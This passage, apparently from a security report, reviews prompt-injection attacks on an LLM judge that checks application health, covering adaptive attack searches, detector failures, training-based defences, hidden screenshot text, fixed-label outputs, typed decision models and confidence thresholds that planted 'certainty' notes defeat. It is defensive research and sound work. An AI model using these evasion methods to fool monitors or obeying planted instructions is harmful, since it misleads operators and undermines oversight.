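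Direct orders never worked in classification and worked at most 15% of the time elsewhere. The orders made to look encoded never worked at all, but they contained no real encoding, so this result is weak evidence about text that a model has to decode.

These failed attacks lower the averages. For forged authority and forged structure alone, the average is 50.5% with no defence, 33.2% with marked fields, 22.5% with the scrubber and 23.5% with restricted output. So the scrubber and restricted output were about equally effective against the attacks an informed attacker would choose.

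Each percentage comes from 120 logs, so its approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/120)

The intervals are 60% to 76% for the undefended forged-authority attack in classification and 9% to 21% with marked fields, so marking the fields clearly helped. Adding the scrubber gives 15% to 29%, which overlaps the interval for marked fields, so the rise from 15% to 22% may be due to chance. Restricting the output gives 25% to 41%, and chance probably doesn't explain that rise. The restriction still permits wrong labels, and it applies only after the model has read the false claim. Even with a result of 0 in 120, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

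The intervals cover only chance variation between logs like these, not differences between models, and gpt-4o-mini is an old, small model. The logs came from templates, and the attacker could not see a result and try again. No condition combined the scrubber with the output restriction, although they act at different stages and an operator could easily use both. The result tables give no error rates for the 80 harmless logs in each condition, so each defence's false-alarm rate is unknown.

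Classification resembles the supervisor's semantic check, while summaries and recommendations are closer to its diagnosis prompt. With no defence, forged structure succeeded in 96% of summaries but never made the model output an explicit benign label. Instead, the summaries left out the attack or played it down, so an operator who searched them for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every success. Monitoring the supervisor's diagnoses this way could fail for the same reason.

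The study also included a simulated analyst based on older published results. The simulation predicted that direct orders would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but none succeeded with the real model. Operators therefore need to test defences with the model they use.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks measures how it handles text written without knowledge of that defence. An adaptive attacker tries a text, observes how the defence responds, keeps whatever came closest to working and tries again. Nasr and colleagues used this approach with several methods, including reinforcement learning, automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants, and broke all 12 defences they studied. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

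Three injection detectors (Protect AI's, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office policy, so a detector that flagged them would also flag much harmless text.

Another target, DataSentinel, asks a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed its behaviour. The successful attack redefined the task's terms instead of using an obvious override, so that a request to classify sentiment became a request to detect spam. The models then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy. Redefining READY inside a log would be the same kind of attack.

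The search received each detector's confidence score and could make many attempts, advantages that an outsider may lack. In the supervisor's case, an outsider sees only whether the application opens, and may have to wait for the next check to try again. The developer of a hostile application is in a much better position because they can test attempts in private.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used an adaptive attack that needed less computation. A small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote each planted instruction in ten styles, such as a system update or an author's note. It made the next version subtler if the defence detected the text, and more forceful if the target ignored it. The researchers averaged the results over 13 sets of tasks, including question answering, document summarising and code completion. On one set, they also planted false facts that led to a wrong answer.

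| Defence | What it does | Task score with no attack | Fixed template succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | False facts succeed (one set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 72% | 99% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspected injections | 74% | 4% | 86% | 67% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected injections | 63% | 22% | 58% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspected injections | 74% | 58% | 92% | 82% |
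| PromptGuard | Detects and blocks | 66% | 25% | 92% | 74% |
| PIGuard | Detects and blocks | 72% | 22% | 79% | 81% |
| DataSentinel | Detects and blocks | 55% | 12% | 45% | 44% |
| Attention Tracker | Detects and blocks | 15% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| SecAlign++ | Trained to ignore instructions in data | 58% | 7% | 21% | 58% |

PISanitizer scored almost perfectly against the fixed template but failed against 86% of the adaptive attacks. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked so much harmless text that the task score fell to 15%. On the questions used for the false-facts test, its score was zero even with no attack. No defence in the table combined a normal task score with good protection against false facts.

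Newer models resist prompt injection better, but not completely. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, and 66% at the maximum budget. An operator can therefore gain some protection, without changing the model, by limiting how often an outsider can trigger a check and see the result.

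*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery prevented all leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can't protect a semantic check in the same way, because it can search a reply for a known secret but can't distinguish a correct READY verdict from an identical one caused by hostile text in the application.

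### Models trained to separate instructions from data

Model developers can try to build the boundary between trusted and untrusted text into the model. They give untrusted data its own message type, insert simulated injections there and train the model to answer only the trusted request. Meta SecAlign does this with pairs of answers, training the model to prefer the one that follows the trusted request over the one that follows the injection. ASIDE changes the model's design by rotating the embeddings (lists of numbers) that represent untrusted tokens inside the model (*Heads of Security*, 2026). This signals where each token came from, and the attacker's wording cannot remove the signal, but the model still has to act on it.

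The Meta SecAlign paper reports that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark of agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate on the same benchmark with an adaptive search.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trace part of the problem to the feedback a model gets in training. A reply may answer the user correctly and then obey the injection as well, and one score for the whole reply does not show which words were wrong. Their method scores each token separately:

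1. They prepare two versions of a prompt, a clean one and one with an injected instruction in the data.
2. The model in training answers the attacked version.
3. A frozen copy of the original model receives the clean version and computes how likely it would have been to produce each token of that answer.
4. Each token z_t gets the score A_t = log P_frozen(z_t | clean prompt, earlier tokens) − log P_trained(z_t | attacked prompt, earlier tokens). Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

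Suppose an injected instruction makes the model in training give READY a probability of 0.8, while the frozen copy, whose input contains only the disk error, gives it 0.05. The score is ln(0.05/0.8), or about −2.8, so training makes the model less likely to output READY in that context.

Peng and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each version of Qwen3.6-27B and let it make ten attempts per example. It succeeded on 97.9% of examples with the undefended model, 94.0% with Meta SecAlign's training and 9.0% with SecOPD. Fixed attacks had a success rate of only 28.9% against Meta SecAlign. The 9.0% is a large improvement, but Peng and colleagues were testing their own method, and Meta SecAlign also looked strong before others attacked it. *Heads of Security* likewise claims that its own newer method resists adaptive attacks better than SecAlign and ASIDE do.

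Even with perfect separation, false evidence could still mislead the supervisor. *SecPO* (2026) defines the task as ignoring instructions in text that the developer has marked as untrusted, but the claim about disk space in the username contains no instructions. In Geng and colleagues' test, SecAlign++ reduced the success rate of false facts only from 81% to 58%.

### Screen text that people cannot see

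If the supervisor sends the judge a screenshot, the judge may read hostile text that the operator can't see. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew a sentence over an Android screen at different levels of opacity (0% is fully transparent). Based on earlier research on human vision, they put the limit of what people can normally detect at about 5%. At 2%, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read the sentence in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19, and AutoGLM-Phone, a small model for phones, in 18.

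The test sentence was harmless, so these figures show that the models could read the text but don't show whether they would obey it. In a separate demonstration, a hidden notice made an agent wait before taking its next screenshot. The delay gave a malicious app time to alter the image file before the agent collected it.

Zhang and colleagues also hid text in the corners of the image, which a phone's rounded screen does not show, and in colour differences that people barely notice. The supervisor can mask the corners, though this may hide a genuine icon. It can also receive the screenshot directly instead of through a shared file, which prevents another app from changing it. A hostile photo-backup application does not need to alter the screenshot, because it draws its own window.

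For faint text, Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing the contrast before the model reads the image, which they describe as partial protection. A simpler filter, which rounds brightness to multiples of 16, shows why faint text is hard to remove reliably. On a scale from 0 to 255, black text at 2% opacity changes a white background from 255 to about 250. The filter rounds both values to the same number, which erases the text. But if a hostile application uses a slightly darker background of 249, the text has a value of about 244, and rounding pushes the two values further apart and makes the text easier to read. An operator who inspects the processed image could at least see it.

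## Restricting the answer to a fixed list

Output bounding means accepting the judge's answer only if it is on a fixed list or in a strict format. In the running example, the supervisor accepts only READY, NEEDS_LOGIN or FAILED. A hostile log then cannot pass a command or a link through the judge, but it may still cause the judge to return READY for an application whose disk is full.

### Checking, constraining and scoring

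The simplest method is to check the answer after the judge writes it. The supervisor's code compares the whole reply with the three labels and records NO_VERDICT unless the reply exactly matches one of them. Application text may still induce the judge to write something harmful, but the code discards it.

Constrained decoding applies the restriction while the model is writing. The software that runs the model sets the probability of any next token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. If each permitted answer is a single token, answer a gets the new probability

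P′(a) = P(a) / Σ P(b)

where the sum covers every permitted answer b. This guarantees a valid label, but it can hide a refusal. Suppose a passage about weapons in the log makes the judge 90% likely to refuse, and leaves 6% for READY, 3% for FAILED and 1% for NEEDS_LOGIN. After rescaling, the judge returns READY 60% of the time. A check after generation would have recorded NO_VERDICT in nine cases out of ten. The operator can add a label such as CANNOT_TELL and treat it as NO_VERDICT, though nothing forces the judge to choose it.

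A typed decision model receives material, a question and a list of options, and returns one probability per option instead of writing text. In an example from *GLiDE* (2026), a parcel has arrived damaged and the model gives 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalation and 0.04 to asking for more information. *GLiDE* gives each option a one-letter code and measures how likely the model is to write each letter next. This takes one pass through the network, and there is no written answer to parse.

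*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines such a model as one that computes a score zⱼ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σ exp(zₗ/T)

The sum runs over all the options, and a lower temperature T gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring one. The probabilities add up to one, so some option gets the highest probability even if none fits. *Decision Models* (2026) compares services that directly read option probabilities with models that generate their answer in a required format, and notes that a permitted answer can still be wrong.

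### What a fixed list keeps out

A fixed list protects the people and programs that use the answer. The answer FAILED contains no command for a repair program to run and no link for a dashboard user to click. The judge also cannot copy the operator's template or another user's login name into its answer.

A bare label also cannot carry instructions into a later prompt. This matters more for a ticketing or repair agent that never reads the log than for the supervisor's own diagnosis prompt, which contains the log and so already gives an outsider a direct way to insert instructions.

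*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to agents. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a predefined list to the privileged model, which acts. The researchers report that the success rate of prompt injection fell to zero in tests on agents that shopped, scheduled meetings and fixed software bugs.

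In the shopping test, a malicious reviewer planted an instruction meant to stop the agent from buying a product. The protected agent received each review as two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance, and used the median of each score across the reviews. A malicious review can still produce false scores, but it will usually have little effect on the median of many. Taking a median would not protect the supervisor from a hostile application, because one developer writes the whole log.

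Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the model with false information, so the zero they report does not cover such attacks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that creates a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. An isolated model reads the emails and returns only true or false. A wrong "true" could make the assistant create an unwanted event, but it cannot contain an instruction to forward the user's mail. The researchers acknowledge that text can still manipulate the isolated model into producing wrong results.

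A model restricted to a fixed list of labels can still choose a false one. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, forged authority produced a false label in 33% of classifications with restricted output.

### How much an answer can carry

An answer chosen from N possibilities can carry at most log₂ N bits. For the supervisor's three labels, that is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per check. Many operators also ask for a short reason, which can carry far more. If each character can be any of the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, a 200-character reason can carry up to 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,300 bits.

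| Answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 bit |
| Three labels | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Three labels or NO_VERDICT | 4 | 2 bits |
| One of eight cause codes and a line number from 1 to 40 | 320 | 8.3 bits |
| Probabilities for three labels, to two decimal places | 5,151 | 12.3 bits |
| Whole number of up to 40 digits | 10⁴⁰ | 133 bits |
| Reason of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 bits |

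Costa and colleagues build this ordering into their system's security rules. A true-or-false answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit, so a rule may let it decide actions that a free-text answer is not allowed to decide. Jacob and colleagues instead allow any whole number, because a number cannot express a command in words. An operator should still set a range, since a later program could decode a very long number into text. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a similar reason.

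Even a fixed list of labels can leak a secret over repeated checks. Suppose the prompt contains a 128-bit access key by mistake. A hostile application might get the judge to choose labels that encode the key, then infer them from how the supervisor responds. With three labels, this would take at least 81 checks, since 3⁸⁰ is less than 2¹²⁸ and 3⁸¹ is greater. At one check a minute, that is 81 minutes. A real judge would make mistakes, which would slow the leak. A free-text reason field could hold the whole key in one answer. Operators should keep secrets out of the prompt in either case.

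The number of bits does not measure the harm. A READY answer opens the application to users, so one false READY may be all a hostile developer needs. If the operator cut the list to READY and FAILED, the limit would fall to one bit, but the attack would work just as well.

An operator can let the judge reason before answering, then pass on only the label. The operator can log the reasoning for a person to read when investigating a mistake, as long as no other program acts on it.

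### Writing a diagnosis in codes

A diagnosis prompt normally asks for free text, but codes can replace much of it, as in Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent. The quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a category from a fixed list, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and the places in the code that look relevant. It gives each place as a file number, first line, last line and role, such as the suspected source of the bug.

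A separate planning model receives these codes but not the report. It explores a clean copy of the code and writes three plans in ordinary prose. A judge that has the report compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. An attacker who steers this judge can make it choose the worst plan but cannot add a fourth.

The researchers tested the design on 180 bug reports with a planted instruction to create an unrelated file. They counted an attack as successful if that file appeared, so the test did not measure whether a false report could send the agent to the wrong lines.

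The supervisor could use a similar scheme. The judge would return a cause code and the number of the log line that best supports it, and the supervisor would display a message the operator had written for that code.

| Code | Operator's message | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|
| DISK_FULL | The application cannot save data because the disk is full. | Which folder filled the disk, and why |
| PORT_IN_USE | Another program is using the network port that this application needs. | The other program's name |
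| LOGIN_REJECTED | The backup server refused the saved password. | Whether the password is wrong or the account has closed |
| FILE_MISSING | The application cannot find a file that it needs. | The file's name and what removed it |
| OTHER | No listed cause fits. Please read the log. | Everything the judge inferred |

Ordinary code can restore some of this detail. The supervisor can measure free disk space or look up which program holds the port, and add the result to the message. This also exposes some false diagnoses, such as DISK_FULL when half the disk is free.

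Software that receives only a code from the list cannot easily reconstruct the chain of causes behind a fault. Suppose a failed update damaged the settings file, the application then wrote the same error thousands of times, and those errors filled the disk. DISK_FULL is correct, but an operator who only frees some space will soon have the same problem. Unanticipated faults all end up under OTHER, though the operator can read the logs for those faults and add codes over time.

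The line number lets a person find the evidence, but the supervisor should not fetch that line and give it to another model. The line comes from the supervisor's log and may contain an outsider's username, so fetching it would expose the other model to text that the codes had kept out. In Jacob and colleagues' design, by contrast, the numbers refer to a clean copy of the code, which the bug reporter did not write.

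The codes should also describe causes and leave out remedies. If the list included a code for restoring the previous server version, an outsider who wanted the supervisor to install an older, vulnerable version could try to steer the judge towards that code.

### Two tests of typed decision models

Researchers have attacked Jev, a commercial typed decision model from TypeSafe AI, in several studies. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested version 1.13.0 in September 2026 on 510 cases adapted from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. The cases combined 17 user tasks with 30 attacker goals. Jev received the user's request, the actions already taken and the latest tool result, which contained the attacker's request. It then chose between finishing the task, using the same tool again and using the attacker's tool.

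The planted text raised the average probability of the attacker's option by 0.043, but Jev chose that option in only nine of the 510 cases (1.8%). When Wu and Lim added a standard phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the increase was only 0.009 and no attack succeeded.

Wu and Lim then used an automated search to revise the text. It tried 24 variations per case, drawn from 72 fixed combinations of opening, ending and repetition, and kept a variation if it raised the probability of the attacker's option by at least 0.01. The average of the best probabilities roughly doubled, from 0.043 to 0.084. They confirmed a success only if Jev chose the attacker's option in at least three of five new calls. Eighteen cases (3.5%) passed, with a 95% interval from 0% to 10%. Fourteen of the 18 had the same attacker goal, dispatching emergency services, so the result is weak evidence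 of how other goals would do.

Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reached much higher rates in *JevBreak*. They took 240 records from 16 tasks in areas such as software engineering, customer support and law. Each task had between two and nine options, and they tried to force every wrong option for each record, which gave 990 record-target pairs. They tested seven models and, for each model, counted only the records it had classified correctly before the attack.

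The attacker could only add text to the end of one field. Another language model wrote this text for each record and target, using up to four parts: a fake boundary, a claim of authority, a statement of the desired answer and an instruction to return it. A search guided by the returned probabilities combined and revised the parts, using up to 256 queries for each record and target. For comparison, the researchers tried nine fixed texts, some of them encoded.

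| Model | Correct with no attack | Fixed texts succeed (average) | Search succeeds | Records where every wrong option was reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
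| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost about two cents or less. In one record, a code scanner had found a real password or key in a public repository. The search took 15 to 18 queries per model to find text that, when added to the unchanged code, made each of the seven models classify the password or key as a placeholder or test value.

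Accuracy on ordinary records poorly predicted resistance to attack. The models clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate, but the search succeeded 19 percentage points more often against gpt-6-luna. The newer version of Jev also failed in some cases where the older one did not. Of the pairs that both versions got right without an attack, 107 failed only on version 1.13 and 57 failed only on version 1.14, so an operator has to repeat attack tests after each update.

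### Why the results differ so much

Both studies tested Jev 1.13, so the choice of model cannot explain why the searches succeeded in 3.5% of cases in one study and 36.6% in the other.

The clearest difference was in the tasks. In Wu and Lim's cases, the model could still see the user's request and one option plainly completed it, while the attacker's option usually served an unrelated purpose. In *JevBreak*, every option was a possible answer to the same question. Even there, attacks on Jev rarely succeeded when the material itself settled the answer. They worked 3% to 9% of the time when Jev had to identify the subject of a complaint, the team responsible for it or the type of a contract clause. When a model had to guess from a bug report which file the fix had changed, planted text could name a plausible file without contradicting the report, and attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time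 across all seven models.

By analogy, an outsider may find it harder to get a READY answer when the application's text contains an explicit disk error than to change which of several plausible components is diagnosed as the cause of a fault. Neither study tested judgements about an application's health.

The number of options explains less. When Wu and Lim repeated their basic attack with eight options instead of three, the success rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.6%. In *JevBreak*, when Jev had five or more wrong options, the search could force every one of them on only one or two of 105 records. With two wrong options, as in the supervisor's check, it could force both on 21 of 44 records for Jev 1.14 and 37 of 43 for gpt-6-luna. But on Jev, records with only one wrong option were less exposed than those with two, so the content of the options matters as well as their number.

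The attacker's share of the input also mattered. In most of Wu and Lim's cases, the planted text was part of a longer tool result. The search succeeded in one of the 468 such cases where the safe option began with a lead of more than 0.1. With a similar lead, it succeeded in four of the 29 cases where the attacker wrote most of the result, and in those four the attacker had written 85% to 91% of the characters. The groups are small, and Wu and Lim looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. Birur and colleagues do not report the attacker's share, but they chose tasks that depend on one text field and put the planted text there. An outsider who controls one username in 40 log lines is closer to the 468 cases, while the developer of a hostile application writes everything and so is closer to the 29.

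The form of the planted text may explain much of the rest. Wu and Lim mostly planted requests for an action. In *JevBreak*, a plain command worked 1.2% to 2.1% of the time on the two Jev versions and gpt-6-luna, which is close to Wu and Lim's result. Adding a false record that someone had already approved the answer raised success to 68.2% on gpt-6-luna and by 16.7 percentage points on Jev 1.13. About half of the successful searches against these three models produced text with no command.

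Other studies should be read with the same care because they may count different outcomes. *DecisionRobust* (2026) found that planted text led to some wrong option more often than to the one the attacker wanted. In its tests, a version of GLiNER2.5 changed its answer in 11.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the input, but gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of cases under prompt injection.

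The operator also has to protect the option texts. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) shows that changing them can reverse a decision even when the judged text stays the same.

### What returned scores give an attacker

Typed decision models return probabilities so that an operator can see how close a decision was and, for instance, treat a low score as an alarm. An attacker who can see the scores also learns how close a failed attempt came. Suppose the attacker wants the answer READY, and adding a sentence lowers the probability of FAILED from 0.93 to 0.71. The label is still FAILED, but the attacker now knows to keep that sentence and build on it. If the attacker saw only the label, this attempt would look like any other failure.

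The *JevBreak* search ranks its attempts mainly by

log(p_target / p_rival)

where p_rival is the probability of the strongest other option. The value is negative while the rival leads and positive once the target does. If the target's probability rounds to 0.00, the formula cannot tell one attempt from another. The search then favours text that lowers the leading option or spreads the probability more evenly. Rounding scores to two decimal places therefore hides less than an operator might expect.

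How much the scores help an attacker is unclear, because Birur and colleagues did not run the same search with labels alone. Against Jev 1.13, the search succeeded on 62% of pairs when the scores gave a usable signal from the start, and on 26% when the target's score started below 0.01 and another option's at 0.99 or above. But the model was also more confident in its answer in those cases, which could make them harder to attack even without scores. On gpt-6-luna, the two rates were almost equal, at 89% and 88%. Wu and Lim's search shows that better scores don't always bring many more successes, though it used fixed wording and far fewer queries.

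Birur and colleagues attacked gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface that returned no probabilities. They asked each question nine times and used the share of answers for each option to estimate its probability. The search succeeded on 76.5% of pairs, compared with 88.2% through the decision interface, and each success cost about seven times as much. When the model reasoned at its highest setting before answering, the success rate fell to 59.9%. The interfaces also differed in their prompts, how they presented the options and how they produced answers, so the missing probabilities may not explain the gap. Still, the result shows that hiding the probabilities does not stop the attack, and that a typed decision model is not automatically safer than a chat model with a strict parser.

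The supervisor has no reason to show scores to an application or its users, but hiding them does little against a hostile developer, who can buy access to the same model and read its scores. Keeping the operator's template private may help somewhat, because the developer would have to guess it. In *JevBreak*, text tuned for the decision interface worked on only 28.0% of pairs when the researchers reused it in chat.

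### Renaming the labels

To counter a planted instruction to answer READY, the operator could have the judge use different words, such as "green" for READY and "red" for FAILED. The supervisor's code would then translate the answer back. *Semantics as a Shield* (Li and Shan, 2025) calls this Label Disguise Defense.

The analysis covered results for 200 film reviews, which nine model configurations had to classify as positive or negative. Every review ended with an instruction to give the wrong answer, always using the original word "positive" or "negative". The prompts used examples to teach the models replacement labels. Four of the eight replacement pairs had some link to approval or disapproval, such as "good" and "bad". The other four, such as "cat" and "dog", had none.

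On average, the related pairs scored higher than the original labels in three of the nine configurations, and the unrelated pairs did so in none. In seven configurations, at least one pair scored higher than the original labels, but Li and Shan picked the best pair after seeing the results, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. A bad choice can greatly lower the score. Under attack, GPT-5 scored 49.4% with the original labels, 61.1% with "happy" and "sad", and 1.9% with strings of punctuation.

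Given the same number of examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 89.0% with the original labels and an average of 83.1% with the related pairs, so the new labels lowered its score. With the original labels and no examples, it scored 82.5%. Using that score as the baseline would make renaming look slightly helpful, because the examples raised the score.

The study has no matching tests on clean reviews, which an operator would need in order to judge the defence. Let C be a model's accuracy on clean reviews, A its accuracy under attack and L = C − A the loss that the attack causes. If C′, A′ and L′ are the same quantities with renamed labels, then

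A′ − A = (C′ − C) + (L − L′)

Renaming the labels protects the model only to the extent that it reduces the accuracy lost to an attack. If accuracy under attack rises from 80% to 85%, the attack may still lower accuracy by ten points, because clean accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, or by only five, because clean accuracy stayed at 90%. Li and Shan cannot tell these cases apart because they have clean results only for prompts with the original labels and no examples. They also worked from stored averages, without the original code or the individual answers, so they cannot check how the experiment treated replies that matched neither label.

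No attacker in the study knew the new labels or tried to work around them. The supervisor could choose new labels at random for each check, as with boundary markers, but an attacker can describe an answer without naming it. The chat test in *JevBreak* used letters for the options and did not show the model their original names, but the search still succeeded on 76.5% of pairs. New labels also would not help against a log line that falsely reports more disk space, because that line does not mention a label. An operator who still wants to try renaming should test the old and new labels on clean and attacked logs, with the same examples in every prompt and an attacker who knows the new labels.

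## Confidence thresholds and second opinions

Many judges return a probability with each label, so an operator can have the supervisor act on confident verdicts and send doubtful ones to a person or a stronger model. For example, the supervisor opens the photo-backup application if the judge assigns READY a probability of 0.98, but sends the verdict for review first if READY gets 0.55 and FAILED gets 0.40.

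Passing a model's least confident answers to a second model works well on text that nobody has tampered with. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had the typed decision model Jev choose the better of two answers and passed its least confident choices to GPT-6 Astra. They fixed the threshold before seeing the 1,610 test pairs. The combination sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of harder questions, it had to send 74% of the pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a similar approach to diagnosis, in which a tool suggests the root causes of outages and uses confidence measures to hold back doubtful answers.

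Neither system faced an attacker. If someone plants text in a log, the model reads it before reporting its confidence, so the text can change both the label and the confidence.

### Setting a threshold from clean examples

The top probability, p_max, is the probability of the label the judge chose. The doubt score, 1 − p_max, is higher when the judge is less sure. To set a threshold, the operator runs the judge on clean examples, which contain no planted text, and measures how much doubt is normal. The clean alarm rate is the share of answers on clean examples that the threshold sends to review.

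Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, aimed for a clean alarm rate of at most 5%. Their procedure would work like this for the supervisor:

1. Collect 100 clean logs and record the doubt score of each verdict.
2. Sort the 100 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 96th score as the threshold.
4. Send a new verdict to review if its score is above the threshold.

At most four of the 100 clean scores lie above the 96th-lowest. For a new clean log from the same source, the chance of an alarm is at most 5 in 101, averaged over the sets of 100 logs the operator might have collected. This guarantee no longer holds if the supervisor starts handling unfamiliar kinds of application, and it doesn't cover attacked logs.

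Two more measures describe what happens under attack. The missed share is the proportion of hijacks that pass the threshold without an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hijack has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen clean answer, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

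A judge can have an excellent AUROC even if its threshold catches no hijacks, because AUROC does not depend on any threshold. Suppose 95 of the 100 clean verdicts have a top probability of 1.00, the other five have 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and every hijack has 0.80. Each hijack has a higher doubt score than 95 of the 100 clean verdicts, so the AUROC is 0.95. But the 96th-lowest clean doubt score is 0.35, so the supervisor raises an alarm only when the top probability falls below 0.65, and it misses every hijack.

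### What the threshold missed

Yao and colleagues found a similar gap in tests on news articles. They asked five systems to classify 200 articles from AG News, a standard dataset, as world news, sports, business, or science and technology. The commercial typed decision model gpt-6-luna and the general language models Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash ran on a provider's servers. For the two general models, the researchers read the probabilities from the answer letters. The small typed decision model open-bosun and a classifier that scores how well a text supports a given statement ran locally.

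For each article, the researchers picked a wrong topic at random and planted text that named it. The text took five forms: an order to ignore the instructions, a fake system note, a machine-readable label, a hashtag and a notice about a test mode. They placed each form before the article, after it or in a separate notes field. Depending on the system, 15% to 54% of these attempts produced the planted topic.

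The doubt score ranked hijacks well on four systems, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.90. On open-bosun the AUROC was 0.55, which is consistent with guessing.

For the main threshold test, the researchers used 200 new articles and set each threshold on 100 others. They placed one of two notes after each article. The plain note falsely said that editors had verified the category. The "certain" note added a claim that the label was certain and a request to give it all the probability.

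| System | Clean alarms | Plain note succeeds | Plain hijacks missed | Certain note succeeds | Certain hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 4% | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 4% | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 4% | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

An example from the paper shows how a hijacked answer can pass a confidence threshold. Without planted text, gpt-6-luna gave a sports article a probability of 1.00 for sports. With the plain note, it gave world news 0.80 and sports 0.20. The hijacked answer had lower confidence than the clean one, as it should. But the thresholds were only between 0.62 and 0.70, because the models' top probabilities were that low for a few clean articles, so the hijacked answer passed. To catch it, an operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.80, which would also send more clean articles to review.

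The figures of 51% to 70% for the plain note are rough. The 95% intervals for the individual systems run from 21% to 100%, because the threshold depends on the few least confident answers among 100 articles, and another set of 100 articles could change it a lot. Yao and colleagues also did not include the missed share in the measures they fixed in advance. Across all four of their runs with the plain note, it ranged from 42% to 76%. The result for the certain note is firmer, because the missed share was still 92% to 96% in a separate run that set the threshold differently.

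### Confidence that an attacker can write

The certain note made hijacks more frequent and more confident. On gpt-6-luna, the median top probability of a hijacked answer rose from 0.68 with the plain note to 0.96. The doubt score still tended to rank these hijacks above clean answers, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, because most clean answers had top probabilities even closer to 1.00. The researchers wrote the extra sentence by hand, without trying it on any model first.

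A shorter addition that only claimed certainty raised the missed share to between 67% and 92%. When the researchers asked for a particular probability, the models' answers tended to move towards it. On the 83 articles where gpt-6-luna gave the attacker's topic at every requested value, its median probability for that topic rose from 0.72 to 0.98 as the request rose from 50% to 100%. An attacker can therefore partly control the probability that the operator uses to detect the attack.

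An automated search over 840 combinations of wording and position did little better than the certain note on the three provider-run systems, because the note had left almost no room for improvement. On open-bosun, the search found text that made hijacked answers more confident than clean ones, with median confidence of 0.98 and 0.91 respectively. A confidence threshold on that system would send clean answers to review before hijacked ones.

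Sorting news articles differs from diagnosing an application, and none of the prompts told the models to disregard instructions in the article, so an operator's own prompt might allow fewer hijacks. But the news task may also have made the doubt score look better than it would on logs. When Yao and colleagues tried a harder task, sorting questions into overlapping categories, the score reliably ranked hijacks above clean answers on only two of the five systems. Telling a failed application from one waiting for a login may be closer to the harder task.

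*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 on Jev. With no attack, nearly all answers that had been confident and correct stayed above the threshold when the researchers repeated the question, and none of those was wrong. Under attack, 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests would have led to a wrong automatic action. Raising the threshold to 0.99 still left 7.9% of the answers above it wrong, and a service could have handled only 37.7% of requests automatically.

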